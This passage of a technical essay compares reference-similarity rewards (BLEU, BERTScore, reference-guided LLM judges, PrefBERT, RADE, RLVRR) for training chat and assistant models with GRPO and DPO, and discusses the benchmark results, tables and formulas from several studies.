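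A larger model already trained on many conversations did better. Training it with the BERT classifier as the reward led to higher relevance scores than ordinary fine-tuning on all the metrics tested, including ones it hadn't trained on. In a small study with 15 contexts, three raters also judged its replies more relevant and coherent than those of two other models, but less so than human replies. Some errors were ones a topic classifier would miss. In one conversation, a host showing a visitor around has just heard praise for the view, and the model, replying as the host, writes that it will be "my first time living in a new apartment".

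The formulas above apply the relevance gate to the model's reply, but it can also be applied to the reference. In Santra and colleagues' method, the classifier's score determines how strongly the model learns from a human reply, so a reply that fits its conversation badly has less influence. A similarity reward could likewise give less weight to contexts with poor references.

Khandelwal's dialogue reward resembles the minimum of three scores, for relevance, coherence and conversational flow. A reply enters the top category only if all three scores are at least 0.8, so two high scores can't make up for a low one. But the flow scorer learns to give a high cosine similarity to successive turns by the same speaker, which could reward repetition. Khandelwal's simulation stops a conversation when two consecutive replies match by more than 80%.

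### Gated rewards since 2025

Recent work uses gates mostly where software can check a condition. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), a model that repairs software gets no credit for its intermediate steps if it fails to produce a patch. *StructReward*'s check of the final answer is similar. Conversations rarely have such a clear condition to check, so a relevance gate has to rely on a scorer that can be wrong.

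The closest evidence from chat comes from Li and colleagues, who multiplied a reward model's score by a factor that shrinks as replies get longer. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 77.2 to 92.8 while its replies stayed about 1,200 tokens long. Ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 with replies twice that length. Multiplication can therefore work well in chat, but here the main reward came from a model of human preferences and the second factor was length, which a program can measure exactly.

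No published experiment appears to have trained dialogue models on similarity with and without a relevance gate and then measured how helpful their replies were. A fair test would also need a third model trained on relevance alone. In RUBER's results, relevance alone accounted for most of the improvement over similarity, so even if the gated reward led to more helpful replies, similarity to the reference might have contributed little.

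## Agreement with human preferences in assistant tasks

Similarity to a reference is a better guide to quality in assistant tasks than in ordinary conversation. *BLEUBERI* makes the strongest case for similarity, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. The voters judge answers to their own prompts, so their votes come closer to measuring helpfulness than the ratings in most dialogue studies, which come from people outside the conversation.

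The researchers sampled 900 votes from a public collection, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. Nine language models wrote references, and the researchers kept the 889 prompts that all nine had answered. They then used BLEU to pick the reply that shared more wording with the references.

| Way of choosing the better reply | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
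| Always the longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

With five references, BLEU clearly did better than always choosing the longer reply. It came within 3.4 points of the larger reward model, or within 1.4 points if the 75.6% in the paper's introduction is the right figure for that model. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. BERTScore and ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU when all three used one reference from Claude. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, so the two probably make different mistakes.

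Word overlap can reward both the right fact and the right format. One user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The reply with the higher BLEU score, 0.18 against 0.10, also contained the figure 6.1 and labelled its two answers by language.

The test was easier for BLEU than training would be. It left out ties, which are the closest decisions. It also dropped prompts that some models declined, so it provides little evidence about when an assistant should refuse. The replies came from 2023 models, while the five references came from much stronger 2025 models. Such a reference is usually better than both replies, so the reply closer to it is likely to be the better one. No person wrote the references, so the 74.2% doesn't measure how well similarity to a human reply would do.

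### Quality and length of the reference

A reference from a weak model can be worse than none. When the references came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, BLEU matched users' preferences less often than the rule of choosing the longer reply, which uses no reference.

Across the reference models, agreement also fell as the difference in length between the references and the replies grew (Pearson correlation of −0.78). Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models in the test, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the replies, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. The paper suggests that longer texts contain more unmatched words and phrases, which obscure the informative ones.

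BLEU's brevity penalty may also contribute. Suppose one reply has 100 words and another has 150:

| Length of the reference | Penalty factor, 100 words | Penalty factor, 150 words | Advantage of the longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.7 times |
| 450 words | 0.03 | 0.14 | 4.5 times |

With the longer reference, the 150-word reply wins unless the other reply's word-match score is more than 4.5 times as high, so BLEU mostly measures length. This fits the 69.5% agreement with Gemini's references, which lies between the results for Claude's references and for always choosing the longer reply. The brevity penalty is still useful when references are a suitable length, since neither the penalty nor the word matches gave high agreement alone.

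### Training with BLEU as the reward

The researchers then used BLEU as a GRPO reward. They took 50,000 prompts with answers from Tulu 3, a public collection for training assistants. People had written 45% of the answers, and most of the rest came from language models. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's output had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference answer, and the policy generated eight replies to each prompt.

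The table shows the average score across four assistant-task benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The Llama model started with some fine-tuning because it could barely handle chat prompts without it.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
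| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, BLEU scored 1.3 points lower than the reward model, a difference that is probably too small to matter. The results with random rewards show that GRPO alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment with the 1,000 hardest prompts, BLEU scored higher than the reward model, 45.3 to 44.1.

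Fine-tuning on the references complicates the case for BLEU. After one pass over the data, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored only 40.0, but GRPO makes many more updates than that. With as many steps as GRPO, fine-tuning reached 45.8, and on the 3-billion-parameter model it beat GRPO with either reward. The references were therefore good enough to improve an assistant, but rewarding similarity to them wasn't clearly better than training the model to copy them word by word.

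However, computing BLEU was up to 48 times as fast as running the smaller reward model, and having Claude write references for all 50,000 prompts cost only $237.

Because a language model judged the benchmarks, two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply from the model trained with BLEU and one from the model trained with the reward model. The co-authors chose the better reply or called a tie, without knowing which model wrote which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%.

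These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. BLEU's version won or tied 144 of the 240 judgements, and the reward model's version won the other 96 outright. Both judges expressed a clear preference in only 63 pairs. Each of the other 57 pairs had at least one tie, so BLEU's version won at most 87 judgements outright. The check supports the view that the two models were about equally good, but not that people preferred the one trained with BLEU. The judges agreed only modestly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the pairs where neither called a tie.

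The BLEU-trained model did better on factual accuracy, as measured by VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits replies into separate claims and looks for support on the web. On questions that need long factual answers, it scored 89.0, against 87.0 for the model trained with a reward model and 81.6 for fine-tuning. It also scored highest on history questions and tied with the reward-model version on questions about current facts.

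VeriScore checks whether claims have support, and a reply can score well without answering the question. When asked about the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave Kane Tanaka's name and said she was still alive. The checker accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was alive.

### PrefBERT and the failure of BERTScore

Li and colleagues report a much worse result for a similarity reward. They compared BERTScore and ROUGE-L with PrefBERT, a small scorer they built to do the job of a reward model with less compute.

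PrefBERT learns from examples that consist of a reference, a reply and a rating from 1 to 5. The examples come from two collections. In MOCHA, people judged whether answers were correct. In Prometheus-preference, a language model rated long answers on many qualities, including emotional intelligence. PrefBERT reads the reference and the reply together and turns them into one vector, h. Training adjusts the encoder, a list of weights, w, and a number, b, so that the score comes close to the rating:

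target = (rating − 1) / 4

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

error = (score − target)²

A reply rated 4 has a target score of 0.75. If PrefBERT scores it 0.60, the squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225. Over many examples, PrefBERT can learn that raters mind a wrong fact more than a different choice of words, which a plain cosine similarity cannot learn. But PrefBERT's input does not include the question, so it has to rely on the reference for what the user wanted.

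Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen models that already worked as assistants. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated the larger model's answers, without knowing which version had written them.

| Version | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
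| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after training on BERTScore, especially the smaller one, and clearly higher after training on PrefBERT. Training on PrefBERT also worked about as well as training with the much larger reward model. People disliked the model trained with the reward model because its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for PrefBERT's. That length may also have raised GPT-4's rating, since LLM judges tend to favour long replies. Comparing replies with a reference may have helped keep PrefBERT's answers shorter.

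PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is hard to interpret. Its overall average, 3.36, is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The raters may also have rewarded style. One prompt asked, "Who is Jagadeesh Kanna?" The starting model called him a film actor, while the PrefBERT version wrote that he had founded an online furniture company. The paper praises the second answer for its depth but doesn't discuss which is true.

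### Explaining the conflict

The choice between BLEU and BERTScore is unlikely to be the reason. *BLEUBERI* also includes a model trained on BERTScore, with five references for each of the 1,000 hardest prompts. It averaged 44.2, the same as a model trained on BLEU with five references. BERTScore can therefore work as a reward, at least with five references, whereas Li and colleagues used only one.

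BERTScore can also fail when the reference is the only correct answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. In one experiment, training favoured the reconstructions with the highest BERTScores over those with the lowest. BERTScore hardly rose, and the reconstructions did slightly worse on tests of whether they preserved the original's gist and details. Training on an LLM judge's scores improved results on those tests, though BERTScore fell.

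The choice of prompts made a large difference in tests with BLEU. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 1,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Average |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 |
| Easy, with high BLEU scores at the start | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard, with low BLEU scores at the start | 45.3 |

Li and colleagues didn't select hard prompts. This could explain why their models gained little, but probably not why the smaller one became so much worse. Even easy prompts lowered the score of the model in the table by less than a point, and random prompts raised it.

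The effect of the references' source has been only partly tested. With the same 1,000 hard prompts, training with Tulu 3's answers as references gave a score of 45.3, while using Gemini's gave 34.6, no better than the starting model. A poor choice of references can therefore cancel the whole benefit. Length may again be the main reason, because Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write no more than 512.

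The quality of the reference model mattered less. Training with references from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, led to an average score of 41.9, compared with 42.4 for references from Claude. Across five reference models, BLEU's agreement with users correlated at 0.34 with the results of training. The paper calls this relationship moderately strong, but a correlation of that size from five points could easily be due to chance.

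Neither study isolated the kinds of reference that Li and colleagues used. About a third of their prompts came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others came from Alpaca, whose answers an older OpenAI model wrote. The rest were instructions that a language model wrote to fit web documents, which served as the references. For example, the reference for "Explain how Venezuela raised its minimum wage" is a news report that says the rise came "on Monday". A good answer wouldn't include that unless the user asked in the same week.

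Answers from Reddit are a weak standard. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare answers to questions from ELI5 and a history forum. The experts preferred an answer by GPT-3 to a popular human one in 62% of comparisons. On the question of why people go bald on top of the head, the human answer gave only a theory about tension in the scalp, and the expert preferred the model's answer because it covered both hormones and the environment. If the human answer were the reference, a reply would get a lower similarity score for leaving out the scalp theory.

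BERTScore gave the higher score to the answer experts preferred in 57% of 109 pairs, a result that could be due to chance. The experts preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and agreed with one another 80% of the time. On a larger set of 1,923 pairs of answers, all written by a model called WebGPT, BERTScore agreed with people 51% of the time.

Li and colleagues' results give some support to the Reddit explanation. After their smaller model was trained on BERTScore, its rating fell from 3.61 to 2.34 on ELI5, but only from 3.44 to 3.05 on Alpaca and from 2.26 to 1.86 on the web documents. The larger model's rating fell by about 0.1 on all three. Both models were trained on the three collections together, so these figures don't show the effect of training on each one alone.

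The effect of the starting model is mostly conjecture. The base models in *BLEUBERI* had learned to continue text and often ignored the prompt. One answered a request for headlines about renewable energy with a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. Training toward almost any sensible reference would improve such a model's answers. Li and colleagues started from assistants that already answered well, and some of the references were probably worse than the assistants' own answers.

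Neither study trained a base model and its assistant version on the same references. The closest test fine-tuned the Qwen models before using BLEU as the reward, which gave worse results than using BLEU from the start. This is consistent with the explanation, but one round of fine-tuning is far less than a developer does to produce an assistant. Model size may also matter, because the worst result came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *BLEUBERI* tested none that small.

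The choice of judge explains part of the difference at 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the BERTScore version 0.10 lower than the starting model, but people rated it 0.02 higher, and the share of answers they gave at least a 4 rose from 38% to 41%. GPT-4 was also given the reference, which should have helped a model trained to resemble references. The smaller model's fall of 0.74 is harder to attribute to the judge, though people didn't rate that model.

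### A weaker requirement

Similarity ranks every possible reply correctly only under the four strict conditions that ordinary conversation rarely meets. To be useful, it needs much less: among the replies actually compared, the better one need only tend to lie nearer to the reference. If y⁺ is the better reply in a pair, y⁻ the worse one and s the similarity score, the requirement is

P[s(y⁺, y\*) > s(y⁻, y\*)] > 1/2

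The probability on the left is the score's preference agreement, ignoring ties. A score can meet this requirement even if many good replies are far from the reference, as long as bad replies are usually further away. The reference doesn't have to be the best possible reply.

A simple model shows why the number of good answers matters. Suppose a prompt has m equally good answers that have nothing in common, and the reference gives one of them at random. One reply also gives one of the good answers at random, and the other gives a bad answer that resembles none of them. The good reply matches the reference with probability 1/m. If it doesn't, both replies are equally far from the reference, and the score has to guess:

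agreement = 1/m + ½ × (1 − 1/m) = ½ + 1/(2m)

With one reference, agreement with human preferences is 100% for one good answer, 75% for two, 60% for five and 55% for ten. If r references each give a different one of the m good answers, agreement rises to ½ + r/(2m). For ten good answers, five references would raise it from 55% to 75%.

The value of m is 1 for a question about the year of a battle, but large when a friend asks what to do tonight. When m is large, agreement stays close to 50% even with a perfect encoder, and it can fall below 50% if the bad reply is a stock phrase that is fairly close to every reference.

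Good replies to the same request have more in common when the request specifies a format. If a user asks for a machine-readable JSON object with the keys "Reasoning" and "Final answer", every good reply contains those keys, however it words the reasoning. *BLEUBERI* gives an example of such a request, which asks whether some financial advice is fraudulent. Two replies correctly said yes, but one used the JSON format and the other used ordinary sentences. The JSON reply had a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100, and the other had 2.7. A reply that shares very few phrases with the reference can therefore still score higher than another because it follows the requested format.

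### Differences between tasks

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, measured agreement separately for eleven kinds of task, using human-written references. They collected 1,752 pairs of replies to 438 instructions. Each pair had a reply from one of 32 models and a reply from the same large Llama model. The Llama reply was the shorter one in half the pairs and the longer one in the other half. Four people judged each pair without seeing the reference. The similarity score was the cosine between embeddings from the encoder RoBERTa-Large.

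The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other three. Random choice agreed only 48% of the time overall, because people could also call a tie.

| Task | Similarity to the human reply | Always the shorter reply | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 71.5% | 57.8% | 71.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 70.0% | 53.5% | 74.3% |
| Extracting information from a text | 69.9% | 57.6% | 73.8% |
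| Questions about a given text | 68.8% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Rewriting | 64.8% | 45.5% | 69.9% |
| Generating text, such as a poem | 64.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| Classification | 61.9% | 52.9% | 69.8% |
| Summarization | 61.0% | 56.6% | 63.4% |
| Open questions | 60.5% | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Combining several documents | 55.5% | 42.8% | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | 48.4% | 43.8% | 62.6% |
| All tasks | 62.5% | 53.2% | 67.0% |

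Similarity did best on tasks where the reply has to contain particular facts, and on fact checking it agreed with people as often as another person did. For brainstorming it was little better than a random choice, which agreed 46.3% of the time. One good reply to the brainstorming prompt "What should I look for when buying a car?" might cover rust and mileage, while another covers insurance and fuel. People agreed with one another 62.6% of the time on brainstorming tasks, so some replies were better than others, but similarity to one person's list didn't identify them.

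Small differences in the table don't mean much, since the tasks average only about 160 pairs each. Some of the agreement may come from length. On open questions, always choosing the shorter reply did slightly better than similarity. People often gave brief answers to factual questions, and a short reference may favour short replies.

Replacing the human references with answers from GPT-4 Turbo raised agreement with human preferences for both RoBERTa and ROUGE. Lyu and colleagues explain that models write more like one another than like people. A human reference differs in style from both model replies being compared, and a simple score can't separate style from content. This is one reason not to expect similarity to a human reply to match the 74.2% agreement that BLEU achieved with model-written references.

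The division between factual and open tasks isn't clean. In a larger sample of about 18,000 Chatbot Arena votes, BLEU's agreement with human preferences came closest to that of the reward models on writing and code, and was poor on mathematics and reasoning. Writing requests often specify the topic, form and length, so good replies share them. Two correct solutions to an equation can look very different, and a wrong one can match nearly all of the reference except the result.

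Whether a long answer to a factual question is correct can also depend on only a few words, which have little effect on its BERTScore. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that BERTScore agreed well with people on WikiEval, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, but poorly on ASQA, whose factual questions have several possible interpretations. Simply checking whether the answer contains the exact expected strings, a much simpler test, did well on ASQA and beat several LLM judges.

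Whether a score meets the weaker requirement also depends on which models wrote the replies. In the Chatbot Arena test, two models wrote each pair, and one was often much better than the other. Replies in a GRPO group all come from the same model and are closer in quality, so a score that agrees with people on 74% of the Chatbot Arena pairs may agree with them less often in training. In *BLEUBERI*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6 when training ended, still well below the 51.2 of its developer's own assistant version. The experiment therefore shows that a similarity reward can improve a weak assistant, but not that it would keep working on a strong one.

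## Using the reference as evidence for a judge

A similarity score compares a reply with the reference, and under plain cosine similarity no reply can score higher than a copy of the reference. An LLM judge can instead read the context, the reply and the reference together and assess how well the reply serves the request. The judge uses the reference as evidence, for instance of the correct facts or the expected format, and may rate a reply that departs from it higher.

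In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt for each use of the reference. Both prompts give the judge an instruction, a reference and two replies. With RefMatch, the judge picks the reply that is more similar to the reference. With RefEval, the judge picks the reply that follows the instruction better, using the reference as an example of a successful answer.

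### One judgement, step by step

Take the user who asks whether she can have ibuprofen with her new tablets. The reference is "No, you can't take ibuprofen with those tablets." Reply A is "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with those tablets." Reply B is "Best avoid it, the two don't mix. A pharmacist can suggest another painkiller." A judge that follows the RefEval prompt would go through roughly these steps:

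1. It checks whether each reply does what the user asked. Both answer her question.
2. It compares the facts with the reference. A contradicts it and B agrees with it.
3. It looks for needless explanation and for content that the reference lacks. The sentence about the pharmacist counts slightly against B.
4. It weighs these points and picks B, because a wrong answer matters more than an extra sentence.

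Because judges tend to favour one position, Shi and colleagues then swap the two replies, run the judge again and average the results. The judge outputs only its choice, so nobody can see whether it took these steps.

The third step still partly prevents a reply from scoring higher than the reference. RefEval tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so the museum reply that adds a true and useful detail about free entry could lose to a plain copy of the reference. The prompt also describes the reference as effective and factually correct. If the laptop owner's reference advises waiting for a patch, the judge has to disregard the prompt in order to prefer the steps that restore the wifi.

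RefMatch measures how similar a reply is to the reference, but unlike cosine similarity, it takes the user's instruction into account. The judge is told to work out first which aspects of the reference matter for that instruction, and to ignore shared words or formatting if the reply doesn't do what the user asked.

### How much the reference adds

Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,385 pairs of replies from five collections in which people had chosen the better reply, and GPT-4o wrote the references. They also tested earlier prompts from two of the collections, LLMBar and HREF. Those prompts give the judge a reference but little advice on using it.

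| Prompt | Agreement without a reference | Agreement with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| RefMatch (pick the closest reply) | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| RefEval (use the reference as a guide) | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The last two rows share a baseline, a prompt by the same researchers with no reference. RefEval improved on it by 5.4 points and RefMatch by 4.0, so a judge that only looks for the reply closest to the reference achieves about three quarters of RefEval's gain. This is good evidence that similarity itself is a useful signal. Much of the trouble with similarity scores seems to come from the tools used to compute them, which can't distinguish the important parts of a reference from the rest.

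RefEval brought the largest gains on the HREF pairs, where agreement rose from 75.4% to 82.7%, and on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where it rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. In the adversarial pairs, the worse reply has an attractive tone or layout but strays from the instruction. The choice of data probably makes the method look better, though, because it favours requests with a clear best answer. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because they are more subjective, and kept only the summaries on which all annotators agreed.

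Weak judges gained the most. With RefEval, Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o agreed with people 86.8% of the time without a reference. With its own answers as references, it agreed 87.6% of the time using RefEval and 84.6% using RefMatch. A strong judge's own answer adds little to its judgment, and matching replies to that answer may make it give too little weight to their other merits.

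A better reference might still help such a judge. One of the paper's co-authors rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial pairs without seeing the replies, and GPT-4o's agreement on that set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But those 23 references were for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its results on them could hardly get worse.

GRPO needs a grade for each reply, not a choice between two. The 11 models rated replies singly from 1 to 5, and the higher rating counted as their choice. Agreement was 67.8% without a reference and 73.6% with one. The reference helped about as much as it did in direct comparisons, but single ratings were less accurate.

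### Which tasks benefit

Lyu and colleagues tested judges with and without the human reply in the prompt, using the same 1,752 pairs on which cosine similarity to that reply agreed with annotators 62.5% of the time. Adding the reply raised the judges' overall agreement with annotators from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4. Agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8% for the smallest judge, another Llama model, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra text.

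| Task | Llama-70B without → with | GPT-4 without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8 → 73.0 | 54.8 → 63.1 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8 → 73.8 | 69.0 → 72.3 |
| Generating text | 64.1 → 70.3 | 66.6 → 65.6 |
| Extracting information | 69.7 → 75.6 | 67.8 → 69.3 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 → 66.0 | 60.0 → 64.8 |
| Classification | 66.0 → 68.1 | 52.1 → 57.5 |
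| Rewriting | 73.4 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 70.1 |
| Summarization | 68.0 → 66.9 | 53.3 → 59.0 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 → 62.5 | 60.0 → 60.1 |
| Open questions | 58.5 → 55.3 | 49.1 → 53.3 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 → 64.0 | 56.3 → 59.8 |

Both judges gained about eight points on questions about a given text, where the human reply usually contains the one right answer. Neither gained much on brainstorming. On fact checking, one judge gained and the other lost, though differences of a few points could be chance. Cosine similarity to the human reply agreed with people 71.5% of the time on fact checking, well above Llama-70B with the same reply in its prompt.

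With judges, human-written references led to higher agreement than GPT-4 Turbo references, the reverse of the result for embeddings. A judge can apparently use the content of a human reply even when its style differs from that of the model replies. However, when Lyu and colleagues had the judges compare model replies directly with the human ones, every judge strongly preferred the model replies.

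*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between tasks. On questions with one correct answer, a judge without a reference had a balanced accuracy of 0.645, where guessing gives 0.5. Given the correct answer, it reached 0.919. Part of the gain is mechanical, since a correct reply repeats the reference. When checking summaries, a judge given a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither. An accurate summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and without the article the judge can't tell those facts from invented ones.

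Judges may also disregard a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the references with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. This is a problem when a developer wants answers marked against a key, but it would be useful if the reference were bad advice about a laptop. The experiments covered only question answering, so how often judges do this in dialogue is unknown.

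### Training on the judge's choices

Shi and colleagues also used references to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40, and each model first learned to imitate them. It then wrote five replies to each instruction and, acting as its own judge, compared all ten possible pairs with RefEval. The best and worst replies became a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If r(y) is the log of a reply's current probability minus the log of its probability before this stage, then

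loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

For comparison, the researchers used other scorers to pick the best and worst replies. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, where a language model judges each comparison.

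| Scorer | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

ROUGE and BERTScore did better than imitation in every column, so similarity to a good reference was a usable signal even after the model had learned to imitate those references. But on AlpacaEval, BERTScore added only 5 to 7 points, while RefEval added 19 to 21. The gap was smaller on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and mathematics and fewer open-ended requests. RefEval did about as well as the reward model without preference labels.

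The table has no row for RefMatch, so it doesn't show whether a judge that only checks how closely a reply matches the reference would also work well in training. Language models picked the winners on both benchmarks, so a policy trained on a language model's choices may win more often than it would if people judged.

Which model wrote the references also mattered. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval with RefEval, barely above the 42.6 it scored when the judge had no reference. On Arena-Hard, the references still made a large difference, with a score of 58.3 compared with 41.7 without them.

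### Scoring the reply and the reference together

In 2023, before LLM judges became common, Shi and colleagues built RADE to rate a dialogue reply and a reference side by side, using the reference as a benchmark.

RADE learns from human ratings of both replies. One part of its training applies only when people rated the new reply above the reference:

ranking loss = −log[exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))]

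Here a is RADE's score for the new reply and b is its score for the reference. If RADE gives the better new reply 3.0 and the reference 3.5, the loss is 0.97. If it raises the new reply's score to 4.0, the loss falls to 0.47. Training therefore pushes RADE to score a new reply higher than the reference when the new reply is better.

Without this ranking loss, the Spearman correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.51 on Twitter, from 0.85 to 0.76 on EmpatheticDialogues and from 0.47 to 0.40 on PersonaChat. RADE also learns to write the reference reply from the context alone, which is meant to help it account for the range of possible replies. Removing that task lowered the correlation slightly more than removing the ranking loss did.

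Training on ratings from the same collections explains only part of RADE's lead over BERTScore. A simpler scorer built on the same language model, BART, and trained on the same ratings reached correlations of only 0.44, 0.45 and 0.34. On TopicalChat and PersonaChat, whose ratings RADE had not trained on, its correlation was 0.47. That was the best result on TopicalChat, but USL-H, a metric that uses no reference, reached 0.52 on PersonaChat.

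### Rewarding replies that beat the reference

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used a comparison with the reference as a training reward for a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters. A judge model reads the conversation and estimates how likely each reply is to be an ideal empathetic response for this user. The reward is

1 if the judge rates the new reply above the reference, and 0 otherwise

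A reply earns a reward only if it is better than the reference, so a copy of the reference earns nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality, and the researchers deliberately chose mediocre ones, with 3 points out of 5, as references.

Comparing replies with a fixed reference stops being informative once the policy wins every time, so Zhang and colleagues removed conversations in which the policy already beat the reference reliably. The reward also doesn't depend on the margin, so a reply slightly better than a mediocre reference gets the same reward as an excellent reply.

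A language model judge preferred the finished chatbot's replies to those of its fine-tuned starting point 65.9% of the time. The chatbot's score on a test of conversational basics, such as remembering earlier turns and keeping track of who is speaking, rose from 29.1 to 34.5, but the original model had scored 45.5 before any of this training. The researchers also rewarded human-likeness in everyday chat, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reference.

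### Turning the reference into checks

Running a judge at every training step is slow. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only before training, to turn each reference into checks that a program can run. In their method, RLVRR, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer must cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. It also writes small Python functions that test style, such as length and formatting, and gives each function a weight. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

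For each key point, the content score compares the keywords found in the reply with those in the reference:

content = length of the longest series of keywords in the same order / larger number of keywords

Suppose a good reference for the laptop owner contains "device manager", "roll back" and "restart", in that order. A reply that puts "restart" first and then the other two scores 2/3, because two keywords are in the right order. A reply that repeats the full sequence three times contains nine keyword matches and scores only 3/9. When Jiang and colleagues scored replies only by the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write extremely long replies, and a 3-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

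The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, starting either from the base model or from its developer's assistant version. These are the averages over the same five benchmarks:

| Training | Base model | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 41.0 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on the same prompts | 36.3 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on ten times the data | 38.5 | not reported |
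| Reward model | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 46.4 |

RLVRR did best whether training started from the base model or the assistant version. Its gain on the assistant version matters because *BLEUBERI* had shown gains from a similarity reward mainly on models that could barely follow instructions. BLEU did much worse in this comparison, possibly because Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random instead of selecting hard ones. Language models judged several of the benchmarks, but RLVRR also beat the reward model on IFEval, where a program checks whether the reply obeys the instruction. Starting from the base model, RLVRR scored 47.8 and the reward model 43.2. Some advantage on IFEval is expected, because RLVRR's style checks train similar skills.

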